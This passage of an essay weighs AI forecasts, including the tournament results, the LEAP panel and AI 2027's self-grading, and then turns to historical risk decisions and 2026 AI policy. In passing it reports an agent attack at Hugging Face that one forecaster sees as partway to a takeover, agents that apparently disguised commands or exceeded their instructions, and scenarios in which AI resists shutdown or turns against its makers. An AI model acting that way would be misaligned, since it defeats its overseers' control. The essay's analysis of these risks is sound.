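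Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, gives some typical values. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) puts the superforecasters at about 0.039 on one set of questions and the best AI system at 0.059. A score of 0.039 is roughly what someone would get by giving the right answer 80% every time. (The comparison is inexact. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) explains that the AI systems answered different questions from the people, so the organisers had to adjust for difficulty.)

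The Brier score is much less useful for very unlikely events. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen. They score 0.0001 and 0.000001, which are both nearly perfect. If 1% was the right probability, it would take roughly 2,000 independent questions like this to show reliably that the first person was the better forecaster.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

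By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on school and competition problems, and in all four AI did better than most participants had expected, according to Forecasting Research Institute figures.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
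| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but how much better depends on whether the four results count as separate surprises. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts gave the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise, to which the experts gave about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

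The AI experts may just have expected more change of every kind, rather than understood AI better. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The climate questions went to different specialists, though, so these results don't prove that the AI experts were merely lucky.

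Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

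The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views of the distant future to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. Skill may still matter for judging extinction risk, because a person's score on 38 questions depends partly on luck, which would hide a weak connection, and only a few of the questions were about AI. But nobody can cite these results as evidence that better forecasters share their view.

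### A panel that is still running

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed specialists roughly monthly since June 2025. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and company staff (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel should eventually provide a much longer record than the tournament, since most of its questions concern 2030 or later.

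AI has already exceeded one of those forecasts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the benchmark, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

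The first LEAP report made a subtler error with its most quoted number. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, meaning AI that could outdo any human software engineer and find new cures for cancer. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard noticed this on the Effective Altruism Forum, and another critic, titotal, explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

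Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that if it happens, 90% of the panel will say so, and that if it doesn't, 20% will say so anyway. The share of the panel she should predict is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

Her answer is far above her own probability. Many people probably misread the question as well, since it came with three and a half pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. So it is unclear what the 23% measures.

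The institute corrected the wording of its report. It defended asking about votes in 2030, which anyone can count, because nobody can objectively grade "rapid progress", and said that the error hardly affected its main findings. That is fair for the report as a whole, but this question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know. Asking directly about rapid progress as well, as titotal suggests, would have taken very little effort.

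### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict the state of AI a year later. The 421 who took part were mostly early in their careers and worried about AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results.

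| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
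| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents predicted test scores well, and much better than the tournament's participants did. The respondents had an easier task, since they had to look only one year ahead instead of three and had already seen ChatGPT. Some also knew about OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the FrontierMath record to 24% while the survey was open.

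The participants were less accurate about the world outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected more public concern than there was. They gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels in the three categories that still existed at the end of the year, and OpenAI raised all three. The 30% was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where many participants had not expected AI to help people without expert training very much. Their Brier score on the three questions was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but with so few questions that could easily be bad luck.

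Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 made about equally accurate forecasts as those who expected it later. Epoch's explanation is that two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about what they mean. For example, someone may think human-level AI is decades away because they consider the tests a poor measure of useful work.

### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is probably the best-known forecast from the forums. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a reputation for foresight because of a 2021 blog post about the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander writes of that post, "He got it all right," but then lists some errors. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022.

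In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace, which the project later revised to nearer 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The worst miss was the prediction that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025; the score reached only 74.5%. The project also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most.

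(The test itself may explain part of the SWE-bench miss. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI audit had found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 difficult problems. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so 85% may have been out of reach for a model that had not seen the answers.)

The forecasters deserve credit for publishing numbers that other people could check, and for reporting a grade that makes their forecast look too fast. But they graded themselves, and the result depends on choices they made. They averaged by category because seven of their 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. The average of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. They had even more freedom in grading vaguer predictions. They had predicted that AI agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They found no sign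 of especially heavy use there, but judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct.

At 65% of the forecast pace, the runaway improvement that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would begin late that year and finish by mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power to slow, which would move the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The grading therefore supports a delay of a year or two if the rest of the scenario is right. It cannot show whether the rest is right, because in the scenario AI systems turn against their makers only after 2025. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that, until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade a claim that a model shares its makers' aims.

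### What sceptics got wrong and right

Sceptics have made fewer forecasts that anyone can score, and their best-known ones about what AI could not do have held up poorly. LeCun's claim that no text-trained system would learn what happens to an object on a moving table held for about a year. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave one of his own exams to ChatGPT, which got a D. He bet that no AI would get top grades on five out of six of his exams before 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the exam ChatGPT had taken. Caplan had won all of the more than 20 public bets that had come due by then, so his record on other subjects did not predict how he would do on AI.

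Forecasts that AI would disappoint in practice have done better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, a year before GPT-4 appeared. But in 2024 he correctly predicted that the year would end without an impressive GPT-5 or a reliable way to stop chatbots from making things up. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and few people would say that this happened.

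An experiment by METR in early 2025 also favoured the sceptics. It randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use AI on real tasks. Economists and machine-learning specialists predicted that AI would make the programmers nearly 40% faster, but with AI they took 19% longer. The result applies only to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their own software extremely well. However, customers spent much more on AI than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey predicted, which counts against the sceptics who expected it to be of little use.

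Another sceptic predicted in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) that "nothing particularly scary" would happen by the end of 2027. The Hugging Face attack looks like a counterexample, but the sceptic could dispute that because the prediction doesn't define "scary".

### From test scores to catastrophe

Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover, placed third among the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey. She wrote in her review of those forecasts, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that she had slightly overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Her record is a reason to take her seriously on how capable next year's systems will be, but a much weaker reason to accept her view of a takeover, which nobody has a record of predicting. She also wrote that the attack surprised her, so her skill at predicting benchmark scores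 had not helped her foresee how the agents would behave.

The tournament's forecasts can be used to estimate how much a good record should count. Its AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and its superforecasters' was 0.38%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 1.7%. Giving the experts 2.5 times as much weight, because they did better on the four AI questions, raises the estimate to 2.3%, and giving them 65 times as much raises it to just under 3%. Both of these higher estimates assume that whoever is right about mathematics tests is also right about extinction, so they are generous to the experts.

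Participants who were surprised by AI's progress also have a reason to change their own estimates. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave 2% by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Imagine someone who accepts both figures and sees an 80% chance of slow progress and a 20% chance of rapid progress. Her overall estimate is

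0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

If she learned that progress would be rapid, she should nearly triple her estimate. But someone who expects people to keep control of even very capable systems might give 0.1% whether or not progress is rapid, and no test score would change that estimate.

Forecasters need questions about the steps that connect capabilities with catastrophe. A useful question can be answered within a few years, concerns a step that would have to happen before a catastrophe, and divides the two sides beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for finding such questions from May 2022 to October 2023, and the cruxes from its 2023 collaboration have the same purpose. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, and similarly asks the company for predictions about what should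 happen first.

A worried forecaster might give a 30% chance, and a sceptic 3%, that by the end of 2028 an AI agent will keep running for a week on computers its developer doesn't control, after the developer has tried to stop it. If it happens, a reader who had trusted the two equally should favour the worried forecaster by 91% to 9%, because that forecaster thought it ten times as likely. If it doesn't happen, the same reader should favour the sceptic by only 58% to 42%. Several such questions, all answered "no", would gradually make a strong case for the sceptics, provided somebody would have noticed a "yes".

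Forecasters could also make useful predictions about the companies in charge, such as how often a company's own monitoring will catch an agent exceeding its instructions before outsiders do, or whether such incidents will become rarer as models improve. If incidents become rarer while agents become more capable, the claim that engineers can correct problems as they arise will look much stronger. The worried side should expect the opposite trend, and both sides can record numerical forecasts now.

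Some of LEAP's existing questions come close. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. But the two groups hardly disagree, and the causes they most often expect are errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. A large enough power cut caused by faulty software would count but show little about whether AI systems will resist control.

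LEAP's experts and superforecasters also forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. This matters because many people who expect no catastrophe assume governments will step in after a warning. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

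## How officials decide when experts disagree and no test exists

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Health officials could not test whether it would spread. Experts privately guessed that the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but manufacturers needed an answer within weeks to have a vaccine ready by autumn. President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists in March, heard no objections, and announced the same day that the government would vaccinate everyone. More than 40 million people had the injection before officials stopped the programme in December. The pandemic never came. Several hundred people developed a rare paralysis linked to the vaccine, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

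Ford had to decide by a deadline and answer for the result, whereas a citizen who heard "2% to 20%" could have waited to see what happened. Ford also depended on the scientists his staff had chosen to invite. Officials dealing with AI are in the same position, but their experts disagree far more.

### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence alone never settles whether to accept a scientific claim, because someone must also decide how much evidence is enough. The amount should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

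Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to judge whether the evidence is good enough to accept a claim, because they can state a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already considered that answer and argued that stating a probability requires the same judgment. A scientist who reports a 3% risk has accepted the claim that the risk is 3%, so she had to decide when her evidence for that claim was good enough.

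In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Three groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Pathologists who count more of the doubtful slides as cancer will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real tumours. The METR investigators who read the transcripts of the July break-in at Hugging Face faced similar choices when deciding whether an agent had disguised a command or just written it oddly.

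Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is still useful to officials. A minister who hears "AI is safe enough" can't tell how much of that rests on evidence and how much on the speaker's view of what counts as enough. An expert who gives a probability still makes judgments, but leaves the largest one, how much risk to accept, to somebody the public can vote out.

### A rule for acting, and its limits

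The simplest decision rule compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and is certain to prevent a disaster that would cause a loss *L*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster. An official should take the precaution if that is more than *C*, or in other words if

*p* > *C*/*L*.

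In a 2023 collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters, the worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. If a precaution costs 1% of the loss from such a catastrophe, only the worried group should want it. If it costs 0.05%, both groups should want it, so the government can act without finding out who is right.

But few precautions are certain to work. If a precaution removes only a fraction *e* of the risk, the threshold rises to *C*/(*eL*), which changes some of the answers.

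| Cost as a share of the loss | Who should act if the precaution always works | Who should act if it removes a tenth of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005% | Both groups | Both groups |
| 0.05% | Both groups | Worried group only |
| 1% | Worried group only | Worried group only |
| 5% | Worried group only | Neither group |

A precaution can also create risks. If careful companies paused, careless ones might overtake them, and people would wait longer for medicines that AI helps to discover. A pause that removes a tenth of the risk lowers the worried group's estimate by 2 percentage points and the sceptics' by 0.012. If the pause also added 0.1 percentage points of risk by helping careless companies, the worried group should still want it, but the sceptics should reject it even if it were free.

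The rule also depends on whose losses count. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if it paid the whole cost of a precaution, an American official who counted only American losses would need a probability about 25 times as high before acting. For a precaution that costs 0.05% of the global loss, the threshold would rise from 0.05% to 1.25%, and the sceptics would no longer agree to pay for it.

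For extinction, this calculation can justify very large spending even when the probability is tiny. American agencies value a life saved by a new regulation at more than $10 million. At that rate, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so even the sceptics' 0.12% would justify spending $96 trillion, most of a year's output of the world economy. The chance of 1 in 50 million implied by the public's answers in odds would still justify $1.6 billion. Anyone could make a similar claim on the same money by describing a frightening catastrophe and giving it a tiny probability. The $10 million figure also comes from what people give up to avoid small risks to themselves, so applying it to everyone's death produces sums they couldn't pay. For extinction, the rule is therefore more useful for comparing precautions than for setting a total budget.

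Officials can sometimes avoid committing to one estimate by splitting the decision. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 flu programme for the government, pointed out that only the vaccine order had to go out in March. President Ford could have stored the doses and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. The research institute RAND gives similar advice about superintelligence, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*. It recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, for example on emergency plans and ways to verify international agreements. This approach works only if the warning comes early enough to use the plans.

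### Biologists at Asilomar and laypeople in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues feared that such bacteria could escape and spread cancer, and nobody could say how likely that was. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked laboratories around the world to stop the experiments that worried the group most.

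About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how research with recombinant DNA could restart. Nearly all were scientists, and many wanted to use the technique themselves. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the programme. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, spoke against strict rules. A group of lawyers explained who could sue if a technician fell ill. Participants agreed to match the safeguards to the estimated danger of each experiment, to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and to put off the most dangerous work. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

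That summer Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. The city council suspended such work and appointed a review board of residents. Its members included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who worked at a hospital, a doctor, a structural engineer and a community activist. None of them did research with recombinant DNA.

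The board met for more than 100 hours over several months. It questioned scientists on both sides and held a debate where they could challenge each other. In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended allowing the research, with more safeguards than the NIH required, such as checks for escaped organisms and a safety committee for the city. They wrote that scientists should not impose risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The council made the safeguards law in February. The law also applied to private companies, whereas the NIH rules covered only research the NIH paid for.

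The scientists and the laypeople reached similar technical conclusions, so the scientists' plan was not much more reckless than the Cambridge review board's. The board's advantage was that people who would live near the laboratory had heard the objections and set the conditions. The Asilomar scientists wanted to do the experiments and had also been deciding how much risk other people should bear from them.

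Nobody has traced an outbreak to the kind of experiment they argued about. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, after researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria rarely infected mice. Biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge, partly because its law made the requirements clear. The early rules were probably too strict in hindsight, but they only delayed some experiments by a few years. Scientists could also test the danger in stages, which let officials loosen the rules as results came in. AI researchers can test some dangers in stages too, but the mouse experiment was a much closer substitute for the feared infection than today's agents are for a superintelligent system.

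### Reassurance about British beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef, and nobody could find out quickly because such diseases can take years to appear. The government appointed four scientists under the zoologist Richard Southwood, none of them a specialist in diseases of this kind. In 1989 they reported that the risk to people was remote, but added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

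Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for years and mostly left out the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The government had banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food in 1989, but because officials kept saying beef was safe, some slaughterhouses treated the ban as a formality and removed the organs carelessly.

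In March 1996 the British health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The European Union banned British beef exports within days. An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk was remote. But the government had been so afraid of an irrational scare that it set out to calm the public, and people felt betrayed after the 1996 announcement.

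The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. Some modellers had feared more than 100,000 deaths, so the later alarm was further from the truth than many people remember. But the government could not easily reassure anyone after 1996, because it had lost its credibility by making a claim that turned out to be false. If Gummer had said that the risk was probably small but that nobody knew, which was why the government had banned the organs, he would have had much less to retract.

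The agriculture ministry was also responsible for the farming industry and the safety of the food it sold. Parliament moved food safety to a separate agency in 2000. In October 2026 the American government gave one body a similar pair of jobs for AI. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force coordinates efforts to keep the country ahead in AI and must also report on the technology's risks, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

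### What officials heard about AI in 2026

On 16 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton privately briefed members of Congress. NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that when asked how long they had to act, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed down.

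Like his 10% to 20% estimate for extinction, the year is a forecast that nobody can check in advance. But it matters more to a legislator because it leaves no time to wait for better evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who organised the briefing, had also invited the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). All three invitees had publicly warned about AI. Yann LeCun was not on the list, so the senators had to think of his objections themselves.

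Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track a bill that would require developers of advanced AI models to have a "kill switch" for them. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. Paul worried that doctors might have to build the switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. They disagreed about inductive risk, the harm that could follow from being wrong. Paul was concerned about acting on a false alarm, and Kennedy about missing a real danger. Requiring a kill switch only for the most advanced models would address much of Paul's objection, but it would help less in Kennedy's worst case, where the system might be able to stop people from using the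 switch.

At the end of the month, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), which advises governments about the possibility that AI systems could take over most of the work of building better AI systems. According to GovAI's summary, only thousands of people now do this work at the leading companies, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then take months. InfoCom, a Greek site, reports that a shortage of computing hardware, tasks that resist automation, or diminishing returns from research could prevent this.

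Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and make the companies report how much of their research they have automated. According to InfoCom, they also propose limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow, and powers to stop dangerous experiments. Under the threshold rule, the reporting is much easier to justify than the limits, because it costs little and a government would need the information whether the worried group or the sceptics turned out to be right.

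The paper's authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Both wrote in a personal capacity, but their employers would have to obey the limits, which makes the paper more credible than a plea from people the limits would not affect. But the paper is less independent of the other warnings than it looks, because its authors also include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. A minister who read both reports and the paper and heard about Hinton's briefing could easily mistake them for warnings from four separate groups.

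### The United Nations panel

The UN panel has 40 members from 37 countries and published its first report on 1 July. One of its co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the panel had included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) describes this approach as cautious. It guards against false alarms, but a strict consensus rule would leave out a danger that only a third of the members considered serious, and a government that wanted to avoid missing dangers would need to hear about it.

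On the page for its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that policymakers need evidence but may be unable to act on it by the time it is clear. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but a minister can't learn from it whether the risk is closer to 0.12% or to 20%.

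The Standard reports that most countries also lack the expertise to assess the newest models themselves. The panel may be the only adviser available to their governments that doesn't work for an AI company or for the United States or China. It plans its next report for May 2027, which would leave these governments about four months if Hinton's deadline is right.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action, mainly because of harms that had already happened, such as sexualised fake images and the profiling of prisoners. Legislators can regulate these harms without a forecast, but rules written for them may do nothing about loss of control.

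### What the American government did

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors, and let independent board members review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

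Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the dates that the administration and the companies set on 3 December. Each company is to hire its auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then too. Harvard did not choose the Cambridge review board, but these companies choose and pay their auditors, who may still be excellent.

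The Super Intelligence Force first met in mid-October and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’ Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The force's own report is due after 120 days, in early February. The government isn't relying on promises alone, since the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is investigating several AI companies under existing law.

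The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January, but Trump can still veto their legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, and many of these voters may have been thinking of electricity bills.

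The bills they will inherit differ greatly in how much they would restrict AI development. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican introduced in June, would make AI developers report incidents and undergo independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary halt work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. A legislator who accepts the sceptics' 0.12% estimate could consistently vote for incident reports and audits, but would need a higher estimate of the risk, or a much lower estimate of AI's value, to support the pause.

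Even if the commerce secretary had this power, one official would still have to answer Rudner's question. When half of the secretary's advisers think a model is dangerous, stopping it may cost a company billions of dollars, and a mistake would be obvious if rivals released similar models without harm. Allowing a model that turns out to be harmless would attract little attention. Officials with this power will therefore probably wait for stronger evidence than the threshold rule requires, unless Congress says in advance what evidence is enough.

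AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Congress had no clear consensus at the start of December on what a final law should contain. Senators had not agreed whether to create a new committee for the subject. By then, more than two months of Hinton's year had passed, and the accord was still voluntary.

### Asking a random sample of citizens

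The members of the Cambridge review board were appointees, and eight or nine people can't represent a city. A citizens' assembly is a larger group, chosen by lot, that hears evidence and makes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers also ask participants the same questions before and after the discussion to measure how it changed their answers.

South Korea used this method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors. The government stopped construction for three months while 471 citizens studied the arguments and questioned experts. At the start, 36.6% wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to abandon them and 35.8% were undecided. At the end, 59.5% were for finishing them and 40.5% were against. The government resumed the work, although it had campaigned against nuclear power. The citizens also favoured reducing the country's dependence on nuclear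 power in the long run, which suggests that they did more than follow a general feeling about reactors.

There is less evidence for AI. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, but it covered how chatbots should behave, not catastrophe. In November 2026 about 150 randomly chosen Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on protecting democracy, with AI as one topic among many, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity and be independent of both governments and AI companies.

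Such an assembly could tell officials what people would give up for a lower risk. The threshold rule needs this information, and no AI researcher is specially qualified to provide it. An assembly would be a poor way to estimate the risk itself. At Nate Soares's Harvard talk, the listeners who knew least moved furthest towards his view, so whoever chose an assembly's experts could strongly influence its answer. The Korean organisers dealt with this by letting supporters and opponents of the reactors each write part of the briefing book. To do the same for AI, organisers would first have to decide who speaks for each side, and whether people who work for AI companies may speak for either.
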